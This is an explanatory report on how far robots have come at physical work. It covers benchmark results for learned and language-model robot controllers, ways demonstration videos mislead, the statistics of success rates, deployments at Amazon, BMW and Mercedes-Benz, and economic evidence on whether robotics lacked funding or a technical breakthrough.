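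The result is also weak evidence about transfer, because Physical Intelligence collected its data after it knew the tasks and could choose its own objects. For the key task, Holson had wanted the robot to take a keyring dropped into its hand and find the right key without putting the ring down. The company's robot picked the key up from a table, and Holson still lists his stricter version as unclaimed. He warned in the interview that a different table, sock or lighting might make the robot fail, and that each step toward generality seems to take about ten times as much data.

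Even so, the speed of the response led him to shorten his forecast for home robots from at least 15 years to at least six. Not all of his estimates for individual tasks were too cautious. He had predicted that the dress shirt task would take 3 to 10 years, and it has not been done yet. Physical Intelligence attributes this to its gripper, which is too wide to fit inside a sleeve.

In January 2026, Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II* set 15 harder tasks. Some require speed, such as catching a thrown egg or driving a nail flush with the wood. Others require fine finger control, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, or sorting a hand of playing cards. The hardest task for people may be putting a cover on a duvet, which a robot has 46 minutes to do. One new task is to wipe up spilled ketchup without leaving residue, because some readers had complained that the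 robots only imitated the motions of cleaning.

Understanding AI found no announced solution to any of these tasks by September 2026, more than seven months later. Figure's humanoid made beds in unfamiliar homes the following month, which comes close to one of the easier tasks, though Holson's version includes two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. A lack of entries is weak evidence that robots can't do something, since companies don't have to try. Failed attempts are stronger evidence, and there are some for hammering. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports that humanoids at that year's World Humanoid Robot Games broke sprint records but struggled to hammer nails.

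The Games include practical events as well as sports. In 2026, some of the practical events took place in mock factories and restaurants, where judges considered whether a robot would solve a buyer's problem, according to a Reuters report carried by the broadcaster SBS. Jonathan Roberts, a roboticist at the Queensland University of Technology, considers these events the true test. He says that small imperfections, such as a cable at the wrong angle or a package that shifts, expose a robot's weaknesses because the robot has to detect the problem and work out what to do next.

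### Language models in control of a humanoid

Testing a company's robot usually requires the company's cooperation, but anyone can rent a general-purpose language model and connect it to a robot. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which the benchmarking firm gave language models control of a simulated Unitree G1 with three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The models worked as coding agents, writing and running programs to move the robot.

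For each of ten tasks, a model first practised once in each of five scenes. It could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. This tests transfer better than most company demonstrations do, although the model had just practised the same kind of task.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart, and every model walked the robot to its goal every time. Astra succeeded in only 21 of its 60 attempts at the other six tasks. The models were worst at ordinary housework. In 90 attempts between them, they put five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

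An October comparison on RoboColiseum, another simulated test, found a similar pattern. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four leading language models beat specialised robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised model at opening doors, pouring and stocking shelves. One language model recognised a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. It lifted the pot properly once the testers told it to use the handles, so it had lacked knowledge of how to hold a pot. A hint may not be enough to fix failures at laundry.

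Real robots are harder to control. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model fully completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks on a leading real-robot benchmark. Each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in computing. Robots' Last Exam was harder still. It opened to the public in late November with ten workplace scenes, such as making milk tea and working a till. Astra and Fable 5.2 both scored zero on physical manipulation, according to Sina's *具身操控双双封0！这份考卷把Fable、Astra丢进真实职场「做奶茶、打咖啡、当收银」* (2026).

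Results are improving quickly, however. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, tracks five benchmarks. The share of their tasks that the best system completes at least 80% of the time rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026, and then to 43% in the next three months. Playground calculates that after another year at the recent pace, the best system would complete nine in ten of those hardest real-robot tasks, compared with about a quarter at the average pace of the past two years. The faster projection depends heavily on Fable 5.2 and Astra, which came out within days of each other, so it could reflect a single jump.

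Playground believes that AI companies have begun to train their language models specifically for robot control, because the two newest leading models are much better at it than their coding scores would predict, but it can't confirm this from public results. If it is right, companies that built their businesses on chatbots are now supplying some of the money that robotics lacked.

### Shared benchmarks

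The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a shared benchmark run from Stanford, gives every team the same tasks and scoring rules. A simulated two-armed robot on wheels attempts household tasks, and the 2025 edition had 50, from turning on a radio to cooking a hot dog. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the winning team's paper, gives an average task length of 6.6 minutes, with the longest tasks averaging 14.

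Each attempt gets a Q-score, the fraction of the task's goals that the robot achieved. If the task is to put four items in a fridge and the robot puts in three, it scores 0.75, but the attempt doesn't count as a full success. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's official *Challenge Leaderboard* lists results on both public test cases and cases withheld from the teams. The 2025 figures below are for the withheld cases.

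The 2026 edition has 100 tasks and allows less time for each. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) describes the ninth-placed entry, from the team that won in 2025. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the company Anyverse Dynamics, reports a higher score from its own run on the public cases.

| System | Tasks | Full success | Q-score |
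|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 12.4% | 0.26 |
| 2026 ninth place (Larchenko and colleagues) | 100 | 27.3% | 0.446 |
| Shanghai system, own run (*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence*) | 100 | 45.4% | 0.641 |

Performance has improved, although the rows aren't fully comparable. On the 50 tasks common to both years, the Larchenko team's learned robot model improved from 0.260 to 0.371, mostly through longer training. The team then used GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks, on which it averaged 0.639, compared with 0.108 for the learned model. The team had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the gap overstates its general advantage.

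BEHAVIOR measures reliability on known tasks better than it measures transfer to new ones. The organisers supplied 200 teleoperated demonstrations of each task, about 1,950 hours in total, whereas a company sending a robot into someone's home would have nothing comparable for most chores. The benchmark also runs in simulation, which reproduces physical contact imperfectly.

RoboArena uses real robots and lets volunteers in many laboratories choose the tasks, so developers can't prepare for the tasks in advance. Each volunteer runs two robot models on the same task and records which did better, and the organisers combine these preferences into a ranking. *RoboArena* (2025) reports that more than 600 such trials ranked seven models more accurately than conventional centralised tests did.

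In June 2026, a model from the Chinese start-up Spirit AI took first place with 1,924 points, replacing an Nvidia model that had led for two days with 1,881, according to The Next Web's *A Chinese startup just dethroned Nvidia on the benchmark Nvidia helped build*. If the points work as in chess, where a lead of 400 means odds of ten to one, a lead of 43 means winning about 56% of comparisons. Even this lead was uncertain, because some volunteer teams had left their assigned evaluations unfinished and the organisers now mark models with few trials, including Spirit's, as Chris Paxton explains in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*. A buyer also can't judge from a ranking whether the best model is any good, because a robot that usually fails can still come first if the others do worse.

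### How a demonstration can mislead

The Shanghai system completed 88 of the 100 BEHAVIOR tasks at least once, but fewer than half of its attempts succeeded. A film of only its best attempts could show it doing 88 household jobs without a mistake. Physical Intelligence published its 52% success rate, but a company with the same rate could leave it out and would need only about two attempts, on average, to film a success.

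Editing can also hide how slow a robot is. Epoch found videos of bedroom tidying sped up by up to ten times, and a video of a robot putting earphones in their case whose playback speed kept changing. Holson dropped his demand for real-time video from the second list, joking that getting robot companies to comply was "level impossible". By contrast, Figure released an uncut hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages, in which the robot handled more than 95% of them correctly and worked about four times slower than a person.

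A robot may also have a hidden operator. In October 2024, Tesla's Optimus humanoids served drinks at a public event. According to Understanding AI, it is pretty clear that people were controlling them remotely. The event showed what the hardware could do, but not that Tesla had the software to run it without an operator.

It is harder to tell from a video whether a robot has trained on the objects it handles. Physical Intelligence's robot turned a key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which Epoch took as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks. At an Nvidia conference in March 2026, roboticists were impressed that a Generalist robot could pack phones in front of them with so little preparation. The company said that it had prepared for only a few days and had not trained the robot in the exhibition hall. Earlier demonstrations could fail because the lighting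 changed.

Viewers also err when they assume that a robot with one skill has related ones. A person who can run a half-marathon can nearly always climb stairs and carry shopping. When a humanoid beat the human half-marathon record, Brooks told Scientific American that a single performance "fools us into thinking" a machine has a person's general competence.

### What 20 attempts can show

Suppose a robot loads a dishwasher correctly in 18 of 20 attempts. Its measured success rate is 90%, but its true rate, the share it would achieve over a very long series of attempts, could be quite different. If the true rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of exactly k successes in 20 is

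C(20, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed. With p at 70%, adding the chances of 18, 19 and 20 successes gives 3.5%. A robot that fails nearly a third of the time would therefore do this well about once in 28 such tests. With p at 98%, the chance of 18 successes or fewer is 6%.

The standard 95% confidence interval covers the true success rates for which the result would be neither surprisingly high nor surprisingly low. For 18 successes in 20, it runs from about 68% to 99%. If a family used the dishwasher once a day, the robot would fail about every three days at the lower rate and about every three months at the upper rate. Even 20 successes out of 20 would be consistent with a true rate of 86%. To establish 99% reliability, the robot would need about 300 successes in a row.

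Pooling results across tasks narrows the confidence interval. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* reports tests of two models on real robots, with 20 attempts at each of 12 tasks, or 240 attempts per model. The researchers' own model succeeded in 57.9% of attempts and an older Physical Intelligence model in 26.7%. The intervals are roughly 52% to 64% and 21% to 32%, so the difference in averages is unlikely to be due to chance. Results for any single task are less certain because each model had only 20 attempts at it.

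The formula accounts only for chance. Twenty attempts with the same plates in the same kitchen can't show how well the robot would handle wine glasses or work in a different kitchen, and a thousand more attempts there wouldn't help. For a general-purpose robot, 20 attempts in 20 different kitchens would be far more informative.

### What the tests don't measure

Most of these tests last minutes, while many physical jobs last hours. Even the two tasks that Holson calls long, frying an egg and taking out the trash, take a person less than five minutes each.

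Few tests show how much work a robot gets through in a day, either. The creators of PhAIL, a leaderboard for robots that move items between bins in a warehouse, started it because they thought existing benchmarks left out what operations managers ask about, which is throughput, reliability and consistency over hundreds of runs. A success rate also leaves out what happens after a failure. A robot that stops and calls for help takes up a minute of its owner's time, while one that drops a stack of plates does much more harm, but both count as one failed attempt.

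No one has drawn a random sample of the physical tasks that adults do, so a score of 45% on BEHAVIOR doesn't mean robots can do 45% of housework. Epoch graded the best robot for each task, so the successes come from different machines, and the robot that unloads trucks can't fold a towel. None of the main scores measure safety around people, and a robot could pass every test on Holson's first list without anyone learning how it reacts when a toddler grabs its arm.

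## Robots at work in warehouses, factories and homes

Robots that handle objects for paying customers have to keep working for months, so their record can show how reliable they are over that time, which a test lasting minutes can't. Most of these robots move items from one place to another, and people nearly always do part of the job. Success rates are easier to find than figures for how often a person had to step in.

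### Picking and stowing at Amazon

Amazon has more than a million robots, but most only carry things. 具身志's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) reports that Scott Dresser, a vice-president of Amazon's robotics business, disclosed in October 2026 that only a few thousand are arms that can grasp goods or parcels. Carrying came first because it avoids the problem of grasping. In 2012 Amazon bought Kiva, whose low robots drive under a set of shelves, lift it and bring it to a worker. The worker no longer walks to the shelves but still picks out each item by hand.

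Amazon wanted to automate picking too, and in 2015 it held a contest for robots that took goods from shelves. The best robot picked about 30 items an hour and failed 16% of the time. A person doing a harder version of the job can pick about 400 an hour with very few errors, according to *Analysis and Observations from the First Amazon Picking Challenge* (2016).

Vulcan, the robot that Amazon introduced in May 2025, comes much closer to matching a human worker. It both picks items and stows new stock on the shelves. According to Progressive Grocer's *Amazon Introduces 1st Robot With Sense of Touch*, Amazon says Vulcan can handle about 75% of the types of item in its warehouses at speeds comparable to its workers'. Vulcan can also sense force, unlike the typical industrial robot, which Aaron Parness of Amazon calls "numb and dumb" because it either stops or smashes through when it hits something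 unexpected.

The ten years between the contest and Vulcan fit a remark by Brooks, quoted in Understanding AI, that he has rarely seen a technology reach working robots less than ten years after its laboratory demonstration. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon's robotics division, reports that people stow items by hand more than 14 billion times a year, so lack of demand can't explain the delay. The paper attributes the absence of robots to the variety of goods and to strict requirements for speed and accuracy.

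### How Amazon fits the job to the robot

The shelves are fabric bookcases, already crowded with goods, and elastic bands across the front stop things from falling out. Amazon's engineers split stowing into several smaller jobs:

1. A person takes each item out of a crate, checks it for damage, rejects anything the robot can't take, such as liquids, and puts it on a conveyor.
2. A rack stores up to 32 items while cameras scan the shelves. Software then chooses an item and a space that should fit each other.
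3. One machine turns the item the right way round, and another pulls the elastic bands apart.
4. An arm pushes aside the goods already on the shelf with a thin aluminium plank, measuring the force as it does so. Small conveyor belts on its gripper feed the new item into the gap.

None of these machines needs anything like a human hand. A person still picks each unfamiliar object out of a jumble, which is the hardest part for a robot.

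Hudson and colleagues designed the system to stow 80% of items at 300 an hour, for more than 20 hours a day. The robots still need a person to feed them, but one person feeds three robots and would handle 900 items an hour if all three reached that rate. The paper reports that the robots work as fast as people, so one person with three robots stows roughly as much as three people.

By May 2025, Amazon's Vulcan robots had stowed more than 500,000 items, about as many as its workers stow in 19 minutes. The trial at a warehouse in Spokane, Washington, had grown from 6 robots to 30 by then, according to Leonida (2025) in *Amazon’s Vulcan Robot is Set to Revolutionize Order Fulfillment*. At the target rate, Amazon would need about 5,100 of these robots to stow 80% of its goods.

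Picking is harder than stowing because the robot must get the item the customer ordered, whereas a stowing robot can choose among 32 items. From January to March 2025, Vulcan successfully pulled out an item in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts, or 90.9%. 具身志 adds that about 19.4% of requests went to people because the software could not find a workable plan. If each remaining request led to an attempt, Vulcan filled about 73% of all requests and left 27% to people.

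Each of those failures can send the shelves on an extra trip to a human picker and add to the traffic on the warehouse floor. Giving up before touching anything is at least better than dropping the item. But the record is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's statement that cases needing a person are rare, or with the 99% reliability that its definition of the task requires. Vulcan may well have improved since early 2025.

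Amazon expects to more than double its number of robot arms in 2026. Vulcan seems to be spreading more slowly than Amazon first planned. Fortune (2025) reported that further rollouts in the United States and Germany would come in 2026, but 具身志 now expects wider use in 2027.

A newer robot, Blue Jay, did worse. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented it on Amazon's news site in October 2025 as a system that coordinates several arms. Four months later Amazon added a note saying that it no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but would keep using the underlying technology. In June 2026 Amazon unveiled its next new machine, a mobile robot that responds to conversational prompts, according to Reuters' *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in US$12 billion Europe push* (2026).

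### Boxes, towels, medicines and battery packs

Epoch AI and Understanding AI describe four other robots that do paid or factory work.

| Robot and job | Speed | Success | Known human help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics' Stretch, unloading cardboard boxes | Seems faster than a person | Over 99%, possibly 99.9% | A worker brings it to each container |
| DYNA's robot, folding towels | About 60% of a person's speed, measured on napkins | 99% of towels passed quality checks | No figure for towels |
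| Galbot's robot, fetching boxes of medicine | About 90 an hour, or 180 at newer sites | No figure | Five minutes of training for each new item |
| CATL's humanoids, plugging connectors into battery packs | Same as a person's, by CATL's claim | 99%, by CATL's claim | No figure |

The reliability figure for Stretch comes from Epoch AI's interviews with roboticists, not from a published log. It is the strongest result in the table, but the objects were boxes, which are easy to handle because they are rigid, have flat sides and are rarely damaged by a firm grip.

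DYNA's robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months. A 99% acceptance rate means up to 2,000 towels were rejected, but a person can refold a towel in a few seconds. These three months are better evidence of reliability than the company's day-long napkin run because the robot folded far more items. In that run it folded 850 napkins, or only about 35 an hour.

Galbot's robot needs five minutes of training for each new item, so a pharmacy warehouse that added 100 products a week would have to train it for more than eight hours a week. A new human employee could pick up an unfamiliar box without training.

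CATL, a Chinese battery maker, reports the most surprising result. Its humanoids plug in connectors attached to cables that twist and sag, which robots are notoriously bad at handling. If the claim is accurate, humanoids can do delicate contact work at human speed when the task stays the same. But CATL doesn't give the number of attempts behind its figure, and the figure doesn't show whether the same robots could plug in a different cable.

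### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In a trial that Google DeepMind announced in November 2026, the humanoid robot Apollo 2 worked on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. It took loose metal brackets from bins and placed them in containers in the order the line would need them. One AI model tracked the whole job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes the project as a proof of concept.

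The robot's maker, Apptronik, says that setting up the model was quick. Its chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that a few weeks of extra training markedly improved performance, which fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The whole project took far longer. Mercedes-Benz was already exploring uses for an earlier version of Apollo in March 2024 (Axios, 2024, *Humanoid robots are joining Mercedes' assembly line*).

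Google DeepMind did not disclose how long the task took, how many attempts the robot made or how fast the line ran, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). How often a person intervened is also unknown. The number of attempts matters because a success rate is less certain when it comes from fewer of them. With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the robot would score 96%, but its true success rate could be as low as 80%. With 960 successes in 1,000 attempts, the score would be the same, but the true rate would be at least about 95%.

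BMW has disclosed a much longer run at its plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, where the humanoid Figure 02 worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday for ten months and helped build more than 30,000 cars. It picked up sheet-metal parts and positioned them for welding. This is good evidence that a humanoid can keep doing one factory job, but the number of cars doesn't measure how many parts the robot misplaced or how often someone had to help. BMW Group plans to try humanoids next in battery assembly and component manufacturing in Germany.

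### What 96% means on a production line

Suppose a robot handles 60 parts an hour, an illustrative pace. At a 96% success rate, it fails 2.4 times an hour (60 × 0.04). At 99.9%, it fails 0.06 times an hour, or about once every 17 hours.

The chance of a failure also grows with the number of steps in a job. At a 96% success rate per part, a robot completes a 20-part kit without a failure only 44% of the time (0.96²⁰).

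A robot that notices and corrects its own mistakes does much better. If it succeeds at each step with probability p and corrects a share r of its failures, its effective success rate per step becomes

p + (1 − p)r.

With p at 96% and r at 90%, the success rate is 99.6% per step and 92% for the 20-part kit. The table extends the calculation to other success rates. The figures in its last column apply if the robot corrects none of its failures itself and a worker needs five minutes to deal with each one.

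| Success per part | Failures per hour | 20-part kits without a failure | The same, if the robot corrects 90% of failures | Robots per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96% | 2.4 | 44% | 92% | 5 |
| 99% | 0.6 | 82% | 98% | 20 |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 98% | 99.8% | 200 |

The last column is a maximum, because two robots will sometimes fail at once. A few percentage points still matter so much to an employer because a worker's wages are a substantial part of the cost of running the robots if the worker can look after only five of them, but not if the worker can look after 200.

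The published accounts don't make clear whether the Mercedes-Benz figure of 96% is Apollo 2's success rate for individual brackets or for whole 20-bracket kits. By the same arithmetic, a 96% success rate per bracket would mean completing fewer than half of all kits without a mistake, while a 96% rate per kit would require success with about 99.8% of brackets.

Correcting mistakes is harder than the formula suggests. To raise its success rate from 96% to 99.9%, a robot has to correct 97.5% of its failures. Trying again may not be enough, since an oily bracket or a poor camera view can make the second attempt fail too. Some failures can't be undone, such as a part that falls under the line. The robot also has to notice the mistake. If it places the wrong bracket neatly in the container, the error may go unnoticed until a worker tries to fit the bracket to a car.

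Engineers can design the work so that errors are easier to correct. Hudson and colleagues needed only 98% success from the machine that turns items before stowing, because an item that comes out at the wrong angle can go back to the rack or to a human worker. Amazon's Robin arms, which lift parcels from a pile, succeed in only about 94% of grasps, even with a learned strategy for choosing the parcel. They are still useful, probably because a failed grasp can be retried.

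### Failures that take months to appear

These calculations assume that a robot is as likely to fail on its first day as on its hundredth, which can be wrong. For example, the leg-cable fault that made a few of Agility Robotics' Digit humanoids collapse appeared only after thousands of steps.

More testing of new robots would not have found the fault. If such a fault begins only after 5,000 steps, a thousand new robots could take 1,000 steps each, a million in total, without a collapse. Inspecting a robot after it fell might also have missed the fault, because standing up pushed the cable back into place.

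Faults of this kind can also affect many robots at about the same time, because robots of one model share a design and those delivered together are the same age. A warehouse that kept a few spares for random breakdowns could run out. Better AI would not prevent such faults, because the software was working as intended. Agility had to find the cause in robots that customers were already using.

Understanding AI, which reports the fault, gives no throughput or success rate for Digit.

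### Robots in homes and offices

1X planned to put its humanoid, Neo, into homes by the end of 2026. Understanding AI expects such deployments to be quite limited and some to depend heavily on teleoperation. Epoch AI noted that Neo did not appear to be working autonomously in a video of it watering plants. Neither source gives Neo's speed or success rate at household work, or says how much of the time a person controls it.

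That share may matter more than the success rate. Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots for eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but says that many unusual situations required teleoperation. Its robot takes about ten times as long as a person to carry out the trash. At that pace, the robot does as much work in an eight-hour shift as a person does in 48 minutes. If a remote operator had to control it for a tenth of the shift, that would also take 48 minutes of human work, and the robot would save no labour.

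Teleoperation can still be worthwhile, because it lets an operator clean a building in another city and the recordings can train the next version of the robot. But a customer who sees a clean kitchen can't tell how much of the work the robot did unaided, so the number of robots in homes will be weak evidence of progress toward human-level robotics unless companies also publish how many hours operators spend controlling them.

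### What buyers do with humanoids

Shipment figures have a similar weakness because they count robots sold, whether or not those robots do useful work. Full-year totals for 2026 aren't available yet, and any total will depend on whether it includes robots with human-like arms on a wheeled base.

Many buyers are researchers. Understanding AI describes Unitree's G1 as one of the most common humanoids in the world and Unitree as probably the most popular maker among researchers. The roboticist Chris Paxton finds that a substantial share of humanoids' practical work consists of moving rigid or fairly rigid objects, turning packages, packing boxes and folding clothes. Shipments could therefore rise entirely because more laboratories buy humanoids and more humanoids do the same few jobs.

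### Why robots do these jobs and not others

The clearest pattern in Epoch AI's review is that robots work autonomously where their surroundings are controlled or forgiving. Amazon's workers remove liquids and damaged goods before they reach the stowing robot. DYNA's customers send towels, not mixed laundry. Galbot trains its robot on each new box. In each case, people have removed some of the variety that makes physical work hard.

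Companies look for robot jobs that are too varied for conventional automation but not too varied for current AI, according to Understanding AI. Setting up each job takes a lot of work, and the purchase price has historically been well under half the total cost of deploying a robot. The range of suitable jobs seems to be widening. Jagdeep Singh, the chief executive of the start-up Rhoda AI, says his company is preparing robots for more than 100 uses in factories and warehouses, though uses still in preparation are far from commercial sale.

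This gives some support to both explanations for the delay. Once Amazon paid engineers to redesign stowing, a combination of special machinery, force sensing and learned software worked without human-like dexterity. But this kind of solution is only worthwhile for a job that repeats often enough to justify the engineering cost. A family can't rebuild its kitchen for each chore, so a home robot needs the general ability that Amazon's engineers avoided needing.

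Nearly all the figures come from companies that sell or use the robots, and these companies choose what to count. Vulcan can handle 75% of item types, succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts and filled perhaps 73% of requests. A reader who saw only the second figure would think the robot needed much less help than it did. Companies also have more reason to announce a launch than a withdrawal, as Blue Jay's short period of use suggests. Repeat orders from customers would be stronger evidence than a success rate, especially alongside a log of items handled, stoppages and minutes of human help.

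## Economic evidence on whether money was the missing ingredient

Amazon could justify redesigning its shelves because its workers stow items billions of times a year. A labour shortage should also make automation easier to justify, since each hour of work saved becomes more valuable. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning that scarce labour leads people to invent machines that save it. If robots are late mainly because the incentive was too weak, they should have arrived early wherever an employer badly needed them and could pay.

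The term covers both inventing a machine and adopting one that already exists. High wages clearly encourage adoption. For robots, it is harder to tell whether high wages are also enough to bring about invention.

### American farms after 1964

From 1942 to 1964, Mexican labourers called braceros worked on American farms under contracts that typically lasted six weeks to six months. The programme grew to supply almost half a million seasonal workers a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, expecting wages and employment to rise for American farm workers.

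Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, measured what happened next. No usable dataset existed, so they searched government and presidential archives for the number of braceros in each state. They then compared states by the Mexican share of seasonal farm workers in 1955. In six states, including California and Texas, it was above 20%. Other states had a smaller share or no braceros at all. Their main equation was

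wage = state effect + time effect + γ × (Mexican share in 1955, counted only after 1964) + error.

The state effect removes lasting differences between states, and the time effect removes changes that affected the whole country. The coefficient γ then measures the extra change in wages where farms lost more of their workers.

Standard estimates implied that, in a state where braceros made up 30% of the workforce, wages should have risen by about 12% if farmers changed nothing about how they worked, and by about 3% if they could adjust the amount of ordinary equipment they used. The estimated wage effect, γ, was slightly negative and statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the data rejected both predictions. American workers didn't gain jobs either.

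A small example shows how wages can stay flat after so many workers leave. Suppose harvesting 100 acres takes 10 workers by hand or 5 with machines. A district with 1,000 acres and 90 workers can harvest 800 acres by hand and 200 by machine. If 30 workers leave, the other 60 can still harvest everything by switching to 200 acres by hand and 800 by machine. Each hand-picker still covers 10 acres, so a worker is worth no more to a farmer than before.

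Similarly, California's tomato growers switched rapidly to harvesting machines once the braceros had gone. The machines roughly doubled each worker's output and had been available since the late 1950s, but few growers had used them. Growers in Ohio, which the change didn't affect, made no such switch.

The machine depended on a new kind of tomato that the plant breeder Jack Hanna had developed at the University of California, Davis. The tomato was firm enough for rough handling and ripened all at once, so a machine could cut the whole plant in a single pass. These tomatoes went to canneries. The machines were too rough for the delicate tomatoes sold fresh in shops.

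No comparable machines existed for asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery, cucumbers, citrus fruit or melons. Clemens and colleagues followed six crops that had no advanced machine. In five, output fell sharply and stayed low in the states that had relied on braceros. Tomato and cotton output fell only modestly and soon recovered.

Clemens and colleagues checked two other explanations for the wage result. One is that farmers had dropped their support for the programme because machines had already made braceros unnecessary, but members of Congress from the states that relied on it kept voting for it. The other is that unauthorised workers replaced the braceros, but more than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered as returning to Mexico, and border arrests didn't rise much in the next few years. The evidence about machines is weaker than the evidence about wages, and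 the researchers call it suggestive.

The study supports the incentive explanation for adoption, since a working machine went largely unused until labour became scarce. It also fits the breakthrough explanation for jobs that no machine can do, since strawberry growers still had no mechanical picker a few years after losing their workers, though that is a short time to invent one.

### Employers who wanted robots and could pay

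Fruit growers have had sixty years to mechanise picking, but people still pick most strawberries and fresh apples by hand. Growers' incentive to mechanise varied over that time, because in later decades American farms hired many unauthorised migrants and guest workers, and shops could import fruit. A picking robot also generates income for only a few weeks a year.

Investors have funded attempts to automate fruit picking. Abundant Robotics, which built an apple picker with backing from Google's venture arm, closed in 2021. *State of Robotics* (2026), by the venture capital firm F-Prime, lists seven private robotics companies that failed in 2025, four of them in agriculture. Of those four, one made tractors and another made drones, so the list is better evidence of how hard it is to sell robots to farmers than of how hard it is to pick fruit.

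Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, had a more regular job to automate. In 2011 its chairman, Terry Gou, said it would have a million robots within three years. By 2016 it had about 40,000. Robots took over jobs such as polishing and moving parts, while people still did most of the final assembly, which involves tiny screws and flexible cables and changes with every new phone. But Chinese assembly workers earned only a few dollars an hour, so a robot that needed months of engineering for each model might not have paid for itself even if it had worked perfectly.

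In 2017 Tesla was trying to build the Model 3, its first mass-market car, on a highly automated line. It had to pay American wages, and hundreds of thousands of customers had already paid deposits. One robot was supposed to lay fibreglass mats on the battery pack but often failed to pick up the fluffy material. Tesla later found that the car didn't need the mats. In April 2018 Elon Musk called the company's excessive automation a mistake and added, "Humans are underrated." Tesla reached its target of 5,000 cars a week about six months late, after removing a complicated conveyor system and putting people back on some tasks.

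Money and determination weren't enough at Tesla, but the company was also rushing to install several untested systems. Other carmakers provide better evidence. They have paid high wages and run long production lines for decades, and they use robots to weld and paint car bodies, but people still do most of the final assembly, such as fitting cables, carpets and trim.

Japan's care homes have been short of staff for years, and the government has subsidised care robots. James Wright, an anthropologist who studied three of these robots in a nursing home, reports that the government had spent more than $300 million on developing care robots by 2018. Yet only about a tenth of care institutions in a 2019 survey had introduced one. Wright found that staff had to move, clean and supervise the robots, which added to their work.

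A country can need carers without being willing to pay for robots. Japan's public insurance system fixes much of care homes' income, which keeps wages low and leaves little money for machines. But a subsidy can't make a robot useful if it creates more work than it saves. The Japanese case therefore favours the view that robotics lacked a technical breakthrough rather than money, though $300 million is too small a sum to show what much larger spending could achieve.

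Wages are higher in construction. Epoch AI says the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers, yet the robots on building sites are mostly specialised for single steps such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying. Sites change constantly, so builders can't arrange the work around a robot as Amazon did.

### The case that robotics was starved

All these employers wanted robots for their own work, and one wealthy customer can't replace funding for the whole field. Tesla could pay for a production line, but not for the decades of research that might have made its robots good at handling soft mats. The incentive explanation is more persuasive as a claim about research.

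Keay (2025) writes in *RAS Industry Activities Board Global Robotics Industry Funding Report* that investment in robotics was almost nonexistent 10 to 15 years earlier and has reached billions of dollars only since 2015. Jang attributed the low investment to poor past returns. "The flywheel of capitalism isn't spinning fast enough yet in robotics," he said in an interview quoted in *AI Is Running Circles Around Robotics*.

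Cost is one likely reason fewer people work on robotics than on AI. A contributor to the same thread points out that anyone can write serious software on a $2,000 laptop that is also good for schoolwork and films, while experiments with a useful two-legged robot start at perhaps $100,000.

Software AI has attracted far more money. *Apptronik closes $935 Million Series A*, a newsletter for robotics start-ups, cites CB Insights' count of more than $200 billion in venture funding for AI in 2025, 41% of which went to developers of language models. Their share was at least $82 billion, about 13 times F-Prime's total for humanoids and robot foundation models in the Americas, Europe and Israel that year.

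The difference was still large in late 2026. Robotics start-ups worldwide raised $9.9 billion from July to September, according to Crunchbase data in Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. In the same three months, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*). The robotics figure excludes what large companies such as Tesla, Amazon and Google spend on their own robots.

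Epoch AI finds that the largest models for robot manipulation typically use about 1% of the training computation of leading AI models in other fields. Some well-known ones have used much less. Figure's Helix took 8.8 × 10²² operations to train in early 2025, while Grok 4, a language model xAI released that July, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 5,700 times as many. Epoch AI estimates that training computation for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, they would have passed Helix's level more than five years before Grok 4.

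Epoch AI doesn't think a lack of computing power is holding robots back. Developers could rent much more, but it would probably help little without more robot data.

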